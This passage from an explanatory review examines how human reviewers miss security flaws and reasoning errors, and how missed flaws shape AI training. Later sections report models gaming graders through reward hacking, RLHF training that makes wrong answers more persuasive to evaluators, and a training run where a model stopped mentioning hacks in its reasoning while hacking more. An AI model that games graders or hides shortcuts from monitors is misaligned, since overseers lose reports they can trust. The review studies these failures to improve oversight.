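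In one version, the program calculates the price of extra holiday by multiplying the number of days by a rate. It never checks that the number is positive, so an employee who asks to buy −5 days receives money instead of paying it. In the other version, the program pastes an employee's ID directly into a database command. An attacker can type part of a command instead of an ID, and the database will carry it out. This is called SQL injection, and it is a standard textbook flaw.

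On their first reading, 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found the negative-number flaw. Checking the input before using it would fix both flaws, but the reviewers evidently recognised a familiar pattern much more easily than they could work out what an unusual input would do. As with 49 in the prime test, nothing on the page is false, and the reviewer has to think of the case the code leaves out.

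The code also had an ordinary bug that affected a rare case, and 76 of the 146 reviewers (52%) found it. Those who found it were not significantly more or less likely to find the security flaw, so carelessness alone doesn't explain why reviewers missed the flaw.

### Warnings and checklists

Braz and colleagues then told the reviewers that the code had a security flaw, without naming it, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 found it (46%), compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number (13%). Of the 66 reviewers who had the negative-number version, 45 still hadn't found the flaw after two readings and a warning.

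No group reviewed the code again without a warning, so some of the improvement may have come from the second reading. None of the reviewers who had missed the ordinary bug reported it the second time, possibly because the warning led them to look only for what the researchers had asked them to find.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested instructions more rigorously by assigning 150 people at random to four groups. All reviewed the same 160 lines of code for registering users on a website, and all were told to assume that the code passed its tests. One group got no further guidance. The other three were told to look for security problems. One of these also got a general checklist of 22 items, and another got a tailored checklist of only the seven items that applied to this code. Both checklists included items pointing to the two planted flaws.

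The first flaw was writing users' private details to an error log. The second was scrambling passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

| Guidance | Found the error-log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| **Look for security problems** | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| **The same, with a general checklist** | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
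| **The same, with a tailored checklist** | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Reviewers given the instruction found 54% of the flaws, about four and a half times the 12% found by reviewers without guidance. Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds rather than detection rates.

The checklists added little or nothing. Some reviewers said they had read theirs only after the review or had ignored it, and others didn't know enough to use it. One with a checklist still thought MD5 was a good choice. Of the 76 reviewers with a checklist, 32 found it helpful, but the 76 as a group did no better than reviewers without one. This is a reason to doubt the Olympiad judges' impression that AI-written lists of possible errors made them better at finding flaws. The two kinds of list differ, though, because an AI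 system can point to a suspicious line while a checklist only describes what to look for.

A vague reminder may not be enough either. In *Influences of developers' perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, researchers prompted 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in terms of one of three identities before reviewing code. This didn't significantly change their reviews.

Instructions may also make reviewers more suspicious of sound code. Neither of Braz and colleagues' experiments included a version without flaws, so they didn't measure how often reviewers object to sound code. In an earlier experiment, published in 2013, thirty developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones. As with belief bias, some of the variation among reviewers may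 therefore come from how readily they object rather than how well they distinguish good code from bad.

This is less of a concern for the gains in the table because reviewers, unlike the volunteers who graded school mathematics, had to identify the particular flaw to get credit.

### What experience adds

In the 2013 experiment, more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Similarly, in both experiments by Braz and colleagues, neither years of professional programming nor years of using Java, the language of the code, significantly predicted who found the flaws.

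Reviewers' habits predicted whether they found the flaw better than their experience did. In 2021, reviewers were more likely to find it if they reviewed code often or said they actively considered security when writing code. In 2022, saying they considered security predicted who found the error-log flaw but not who found the MD5 flaw. These analyses included many variables and at most 150 people, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience.

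Specific knowledge probably matters more than years of work. The only reviewer who found the error-log flaw without guidance worked at a bank that warns its staff about sensitive information in logs. Two security engineers who tried the task while Braz and colleagues were developing it found both flaws. They had only two and five years of security experience, though two people are too few to estimate a detection rate.

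The reviewers' explanations for missing a flaw also suggest that lack of knowledge and lack of attention are separate problems. Among those told to look for security problems, the most common explanation for missing the MD5 flaw was a lack of knowledge or experience, while for the error-log flaw it was that they had overlooked it. Anyone who knows that MD5 is unsafe can spot that flaw from the name, but spotting the error-log flaw requires working out what the program will write to the log.

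### Time and length

The effect of time fits this distinction. In the 2022 experiment, reviewers who spent longer were significantly more likely to find the error-log flaw, after accounting for their instructions and background. The relationship was weaker for the MD5 flaw and not statistically significant. More time can help a reviewer trace where information goes, but a reviewer who doesn't know a necessary fact would still have to look it up.

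But reviewers chose how long to spend, so the more conscientious ones may have taken longer and found more. Writing a comment about a flaw also takes time, which would make successful reviews longer even if the extra time didn't help. In the 2021 experiment, the length of the first review didn't significantly predict success.

Imposing a deadline would distinguish between these explanations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment outside software in which people relying on automation made more severe errors under time pressure, but not more frequent ones. It cautions that this result may not hold for code review.

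Length has a clearer effect. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes experimental evidence that larger and more complex changes make reviewers perform worse. It also reports that people with greater working memory, the capacity to keep several things in mind at once, are better at finding defects that involve separate parts of the code. *First Come First Served* (2022) adds that working memory is only weakly associated with finding other types of defect.

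The detection rates in this section may be too optimistic for long programs. Braz and colleagues' reviewers had at most 160 lines to read, and in METR's study the original human patches changed about 17 lines on average. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) used larger tasks, whose human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, but METR's own staff did the reviewing.

Project records show how people review code at work, but not what they miss. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code as AI use grew. Its authors see this as a sign of reduced attention, but the rate would also fall if reviewers wrote just as many comments on longer changes. It also fell for changes with no detectable AI use, although some of those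 may have involved AI.

Other records suggest that people review some AI-written code more, and much of it not at all. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers took 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or the code needed more corrections. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated changes in their data received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing for the rest. The two findings are compatible because only reviewed changes can have extra rounds.

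### Do labels change how carefully people look?

Knowing that AI wrote the code might make reviewers more suspicious or more trusting. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files of Python code. People had written all of it, but some sections were labelled as the work of an AI tool. Each section had the label for some participants and not for others.

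Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was more complex. The distance their eyes jumped between points didn't change, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that participants were equally thorough. But the labelled sections were highlighted on the screen and came with the supposed instructions to the AI tool, and either could have attracted attention. The researchers planted faults in the code but didn't measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

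Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, in which 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. A statement that the code's author had used AI made no detectable difference to the engineers' ratings or to how many comments they wrote. Nearly all of them used AI to write code themselves, so they had little reason to see it as unusual. Some may also have missed the statement, which appeared in a short description of the change.

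The author's job title did have a small effect, about 0.15 standard deviations. Engineers rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when it supposedly came from a principal engineer instead of a beginner. A senior job title, like a believable conclusion, seems to make people judge work more generously. The engineers wrote about as many comments in either case, so there was no sign that they checked the principal engineer's code less, but the number of comments is a crude measure of checking.

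Butler and colleagues didn't report how many bugs the engineers found, but they noticed that some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs. Partway through the experiment, they began requiring at least one comment per review, though a reviewer could meet that requirement without finding the bug.

### Passing tests and scrutiny

It is still unclear whether seeing that code has passed its tests makes reviewers less careful. The reviewers in the 2022 security experiment all assumed that the tests passed, and METR told its maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. Neither study showed the same code to other reviewers without this information.

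Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment by Bertram and others in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a machine had written the patch. The reviewers may have been using the tests to find out what the patch did, which would be sensible, or they may have been relying on the tests instead of checking the code themselves.

However, paying attention to tests doesn't necessarily make reviewers miss more defects. The 2021 literature review describes a controlled experiment in which some reviewers read the tests before the program and others read them afterwards. Both groups found the same share of defects in the program, but those who started with the tests found more defects in the tests. The experiment compared reading orders, so it doesn't show what happens when reviewers also know that the tests passed.

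The tests may be wrong, especially when an AI system writes both the tests and the program. If it treats 49 as prime, it may write a test that requires the program to do the same, and the faulty program will pass. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how accurately 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements of what should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

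If these were simple yes-or-no verdicts, the programmers had a detection rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%. That is a score of about 0.6 on the sensitivity measure from the syllogism research, compared with 1.6 for the volunteers who graded school mathematics. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but professional tools clearly don't make this kind of judgement easy. Poor explanations of the assertions made the programmers less accurate and more confident.

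Planted flaws may also make reviewers look better than they are. Mahmud (2026, *RTLReviewBench*) gave twelve AI models hardware designs, written as code, that contained either artificial bugs or real mistakes by other AI models. On the same 42 designs, the reviewing models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug often changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that a model wrote to look right. If human reviewers show the same difference, they will miss more of the mistakes in real AI-written code than experiments with planted flaws suggest.

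## What missed flaws do when human grades train or check AI

Missing a flaw in a program does more harm when developers use the reviewer's verdict to train a model than when they use it only to check that program, because training makes a model more likely to produce whatever its graders accept. If graders miss some kinds of flaws more often than others, those kinds are more likely to remain after training.

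### The reward for a flaw that graders miss

Suppose a model earns 1 point when a grader accepts its solution and 0 when the grader rejects it as flawed. Among solutions with right answers, graders reject a share d of those with flawed reasoning (the detection rate) and a share f of those with sound reasoning (the false-alarm rate). On average, a sound solution earns 1 − f and a flawed one earns 1 − d, so sound reasoning earns d − f more.

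Outcome supervision accepts every right answer, so both rates and the gap between them are zero. For the volunteers who graded school mathematics, the gap is 0.745 − 0.169, or about 0.58.

That figure averages over flaws that differ a lot. The volunteers caught about 50% of missing steps and, on the estimate given earlier, 83% of other flaws. Suppose 80% of a model's right answers are sound, 10% have a missing step and 10% have another flaw. Developers keep the solutions that graders accept, retrain the model on them, and repeat. If the retrained model produces each kind of solution in the proportions it was shown, the mix changes like this:

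| | Sound | Missing step | Other flaw | Share of flaws that graders catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 67% |
| **After one round** | 90.8% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 58% |
| **After two rounds** | 95.2% | 4.3% | 0.5% | 53% |

The training cuts flawed solutions from 20% to about 5%. But nine in ten of the remaining flaws are missing steps, and the graders catch a smaller share of flaws than before, though they are just as careful.

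Training can also make flaws more common, even when graders usually catch them. Wrong answers earn no reward, so a method's average reward depends partly on how often it reaches the right answer. If a sound method does so with probability s and a faulty shortcut with probability t, the sound method earns s(1 − f) on average and the shortcut earns t(1 − d). At the volunteers' rates, the shortcut earns more once t is over 3.3 times s, since 0.831 / 0.255 = 3.3. A model that can derive the answers to 20% of some hard problems, but has memorised the answers to 70%, would therefore earn slightly more by writing invalid working and stating the answer from memory. If the flaw is a missing step, the shortcut earns more once t is over 1.7 times s.

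A flaw can spread without any such advantage if graders accept it more often than sound work, so that d is less than f. This could happen when the sound version includes a tedious step that makes graders suspicious. With f at 0.169 and d at 0.10, the odds of the flaw rise by about 8% a round. A flaw that starts in 1 solution in 1,000 would appear in half of them after 87 rounds.

Real training is more complicated than this, and researchers have only recently begun to measure such pressures directly. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for identifying which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

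### Right answers without better reasoning

An early experiment fits the prediction that outcome supervision does not improve the reasoning behind right answers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model on GSM8K in several ways. One version learned to imitate human-written solutions, a form of process supervision. Another wrote its own solutions and learned from those with right answers, regardless of the steps.

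The two versions got similar shares of answers wrong (22.3% and 23.5%), but annotators found errors in the reasoning behind 11.4% of the right answers from the version that had imitated people and 19.8% of those from the version trained on answers. One of these solutions was for a problem about how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The solution included the statement "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

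The researchers then further trained the version that had imitated people, this time on final answers. Its wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, but the share of its right answers with errors in their reasoning went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Outcome labels did much better when the researchers used them to train a reward model, a program that predicts a grade. At each step of a solution, the model predicted whether the final answer would be right, and the researchers used these predictions to help choose among 96 solutions to each problem. The rate of reasoning errors behind right answers fell from 11.4% to 4.4%, nearly as low as the 3.5% for a reward model trained on human labels for each step. The outcome-trained model's predictions matched the step labels more often (85%) than they matched the answer labels it was trained on (77%).

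Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising good steps was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. So the gap of zero applies to a direct check of the answer, and a program trained to predict the result of that check may learn to recognise good steps instead. They warn that this may depend on the subject, because false steps rarely lead to right answers in school mathematics. On Olympiad problems, where experts have found faulty reasoning behind up to half of the right answers, labels based only on the answer would be much less informative about the reasoning.

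The step labels came from annotators who saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. To qualify, candidates had to find the mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and 21 of 91 did. The researchers later discarded the work of four annotators who often disagreed with the others. That left labels for 1,560 solutions, all to problems where the model's most common answer was wrong.

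On those problems, annotators agreed 92% of the time about which step went wrong first. When they judged only solutions with right answers, they agreed 87% of the time on whether there was any mistake. The 87% is misleadingly high, because most of these solutions were sound and two annotators who rarely flag mistakes will usually agree. On a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.915 on the first task and 0.34 on the second.

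### 800,000 step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected far more labels on harder problems. People hired by OpenAI labelled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were misleading but technically valid. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. A screenshot of the labelling page shows the right answer after the problem.

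The researchers mostly chose solutions to label that had a wrong answer but that their latest reward model rated highly. The model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each, so the labels were likely to correct the model. In a simulation, choosing solutions at random took 2.6 times as much data as choosing them in roughly this way.

It also meant that labellers mostly worked on solutions they could tell were wrong. A reward model trained this way gets few examples of right answers reached through flawed reasoning, and their labels are probably the least reliable, since the labeller has no cue to keep looking for errors.

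Even so, the labels helped. The researchers had reward models pick the best of 100 solutions to each of 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The model trained on step labels picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

Those two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with smaller models, varying only the labels. The large reward model replaced the human labellers. Models trained on step labels did best, followed by those trained on the large model's single verdict on each whole solution, then those trained on a check of the final answer. The researchers attributed the gap between the last two to solutions that reach right answers through wrong reasoning, which the answer check labels as good. This is fairly direct evidence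 that mislabelling such solutions in a grader's training data makes the grader worse.

But they scored every reward model by whether the solution it picked had the right answer, so they did not measure how often the solution's reasoning was sound. They also did not train the model that wrote the solutions to score well with the reward model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which flaws remain when a model learns from its grades.

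### Cheaper labels

Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), step labels now come mostly from human annotators or from sampled continuations. Sampled continuations bring back a form of outcome supervision, because a step's score depends on how often continuations from that step reach the right answer.

*LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from the proof checker Lean and uses them to train a grader that reads ordinary prose. Other new graders write out their reasons before they judge a step, though *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that most of this research still concerns formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to all learned step graders because a model can learn to game them, and proposes fixed checks written as code. Such checks can't cover most of what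 makes a prose argument valid, but the objection is serious because a learned grader also learns to miss the flaws that its labelers missed.

### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns from the approval of people who can make mistakes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate people's judgements, then trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

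In one task, the language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 people hired online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and they had three minutes per question. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each one. They could write and run their own tests. All the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

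The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs:

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions, with rewards based on verdicts on similar arguments** | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Questions, with rewards based on general chatbot preferences** | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Programs** | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points. In the first row's experiment, 58.5% of the evaluators' verdicts were wrong after training, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

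The graders put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer (558 seconds, against 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests. But the model's arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and its invented evidence more convincing.

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. Because evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. One of these programs passed 26.8% of the full set of tests but all of the evaluator's. The untrained model's program for the same problem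 passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the faulty reward, rather than training itself, caused the problem.

These percentages cover only wrong outputs. The experiment shows that training on approval from graders who make mistakes can make wrong work more persuasive, but it did not test whether flawed reasoning behind a right answer also becomes harder to catch. The programs come closest to that case, since they gave the right output on every input the evaluator tried. The models were also small by current standards, and evaluators with more time or skill might have caught more errors.

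### A penalty on written reasoning

Grading a reasoning trace may make its steps more valid but make the trace worse evidence of what the model was doing.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's October 2026 account of safety work on its new model, describes a case of this. In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

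The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty likely caused the drop in mentions.

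If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen an improvement, even though unmentioned hacks had quadrupled.

A model can avoid the penalty for a shortcut by giving it up or by no longer mentioning it. Only the second keeps the points that the shortcut earns, so training can reward the model for hiding it. The same shortcut is detected less often when the reasoning doesn't openly describe it.

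This matters because the reasoning is valuable evidence. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o look for reward hacking by a stronger model on programming tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the stronger model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

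Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This reason doesn't apply to grading proofs, because a proof's validity depends only on what is written, and a model that learns to write valid proofs has learned what its graders wanted. Developers can grade the finished solution without grading the working that precedes it. This approach fails if they want the finished solution to show how the model found its answer, since a valid argument need not be the one the model used.

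### Adding a second grader

Double grading is the simplest remedy. If either of two independent graders can reject a solution, the detection rate becomes 1 − (1 − d)² and the false-alarm rate 1 − (1 − f)². As in the earlier example with 1,000 right answers, this catches more flaws but raises more false alarms. The table adds the effect on the reward gap, at the volunteers' rates:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Reward gap |
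|---|---|---|---|
| **One grader** | 74.5% | 16.9% | 0.58 |
| **Either of two can reject** | 93.5% | 30.9% | 0.63 |
| **Both must reject** | 55.5% | 2.9% | 0.53 |
| **Either can reject, but both miss the same flaws** | 74.5% | 30.9% | 0.44 |

Doubling the number of grades widens the gap by only 0.05, because extra false alarms offset most of the extra detections. The benefit is larger for flaws that each grader often misses, such as missing steps, where the gap grows from 0.33 to 0.44. A second grader also makes faulty shortcuts much less rewarding. A shortcut would have to reach the right answer 10.6 times as often as a sound method to earn more reward, up from 3.3 times with one grader.

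These gains depend on the graders missing different flaws. In the last row, they miss the same flaws but raise false alarms independently, so adding the second grader makes the training signal worse. A correlation of about 0.26 between their misses is enough to cancel the gain in the reward gap, and two people with the same training and instructions could easily have a higher correlation.

The double grading by Uesato and colleagues shows how much two annotators can disagree. Across the ten models in the comparison, at least one annotator flagged an average of 13.6% of the solutions with right answers, but both flagged only 2.4%. When one annotator flagged a solution, the other did so about 30% of the time.

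We can't tell from such figures who was right. Annotators who catch every flaw but wrongly flag 6% of sound solutions would produce them if 2% of the solutions were flawed. So would annotators who never flag a sound solution but catch only 30% of the flaws, if 27% of the solutions were flawed. The truth is probably somewhere between. Some flags were certainly mistaken, since the researchers printed five flagged solutions and considered one of them, whose only fault was a blank line, to be correct.

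### AI critics and hidden answers

An AI critic could help graders find flaws that two people would both miss. Suppose that, among the solutions a grader would otherwise have accepted, the critic persuades the grader to reject a share x of the flawed ones and a share y of the sound ones. At the volunteers' rates, the grader accepts 83.1% of sound solutions and 25.5% of flawed ones, so the reward gap widens only if x is more than 3.3 times y. A critic that persuaded the grader to reject 30% of those flawed solutions and 10% of those sound ones would narrow the reward gap.

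The requirement is looser when developers just keep the accepted solutions and retrain on them. The ratio between the two acceptance rates then matters most. Any critic with x greater than y improves that ratio, but it also throws away more sound work.

It is hard to say whether critics meet either requirement for flaws behind right answers. Wen and colleagues list critiques, AI-written tests and debates between models among the ways to help human evaluators, but note that most studies up to 2024 had not tried them on subtle, misleading errors. The Olympiad judges found AI-written lists of possible errors useful, though nobody measured how many more flaws the judges caught with them. A critic may also share the human graders' weaknesses. Several of the models that graded school mathematics often accepted missing steps too. If developers train the critic on whether people find its objections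 convincing, they recreate the problem that RLHF had with arguments.

In the physics experiment with AI graders, withholding the reference answer raised both detection and false alarms. The reason to withhold it is that knowing an answer is right may make a grader more lenient. The reward gap was about 0.18 without the answer and 0.20 with it, too close to tell apart with only 24 flawed solutions. The gap was also about 0.20 when graders had to commit to a verdict before seeing the answer.

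The better reason to try hiding the reference answer from human graders is that they often don't need it. A program can reject solutions with wrong final answers, and a person can then judge the reasoning in the rest without seeing the reference. Graders who solve the problem themselves will still know the answer, and those who can't may find the steps much harder to follow without a reference. Both effects would need to be measured.

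### Can graders be good enough on average?

Graders arguably don't have to be very reliable, because training averages over thousands of grades and random mistakes tend to cancel out. If the reward gap between sound and flawed solutions is 0.58, a standard statistical test needs about eight grades of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the gap is 0.05, it needs about 1,000 of each. Poor graders make training slower and more expensive, but they still push the model in the right direction as long as every kind of flaw earns less than sound work.

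The same is true of checking. Graders who can't be trusted on one solution can still estimate how often a model's reasoning is flawed. If they flag a share r of its right answers, the true share of flawed ones is

(r − f) / (d − f)

If graders with the volunteers' error rates flag 28.4% of a random sample, the formula gives (0.284 − 0.169) / 0.576, or 20%. With a sample of 400 solutions, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, which is accurate enough to compare models or to notice that one has become much worse.

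Training can change graders' error rates by changing what they see, but both arguments treat those rates as fixed. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the detection rate for wrong answers to questions fell from 59% to 35% with the first reward model, and the rate for faulty programs fell from 70% to 52%. If training lowered the detection rate for flawed reasoning from 74.5% to 53%, and 20% of solutions were still flawed, graders would flag 24.1% of all solutions. Anyone who used the old detection rate in the formula would estimate that 13% were flawed, and a larger sample would make them more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

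How much missed flaws matter depends mainly on the task. In school mathematics, a model can usually reach the answer through sound reasoning, so it gains little from shortcuts and mediocre graders may be good enough. It gains much more from shortcuts on problems it can rarely solve properly, where people also find flaws hardest to confirm. The incentive to take shortcuts may be stronger still outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues point out, for example, that manipulating users may raise their satisfaction ratings.

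To find out whether the detection rate has fallen, developers can measure it again on the trained model's solutions. They need a check that wasn't used in training, such as review by experts with no time limit or, where someone can formalise the argument, Lean. The check has to include solutions that the ordinary graders accepted, because those contain the flaws they missed.
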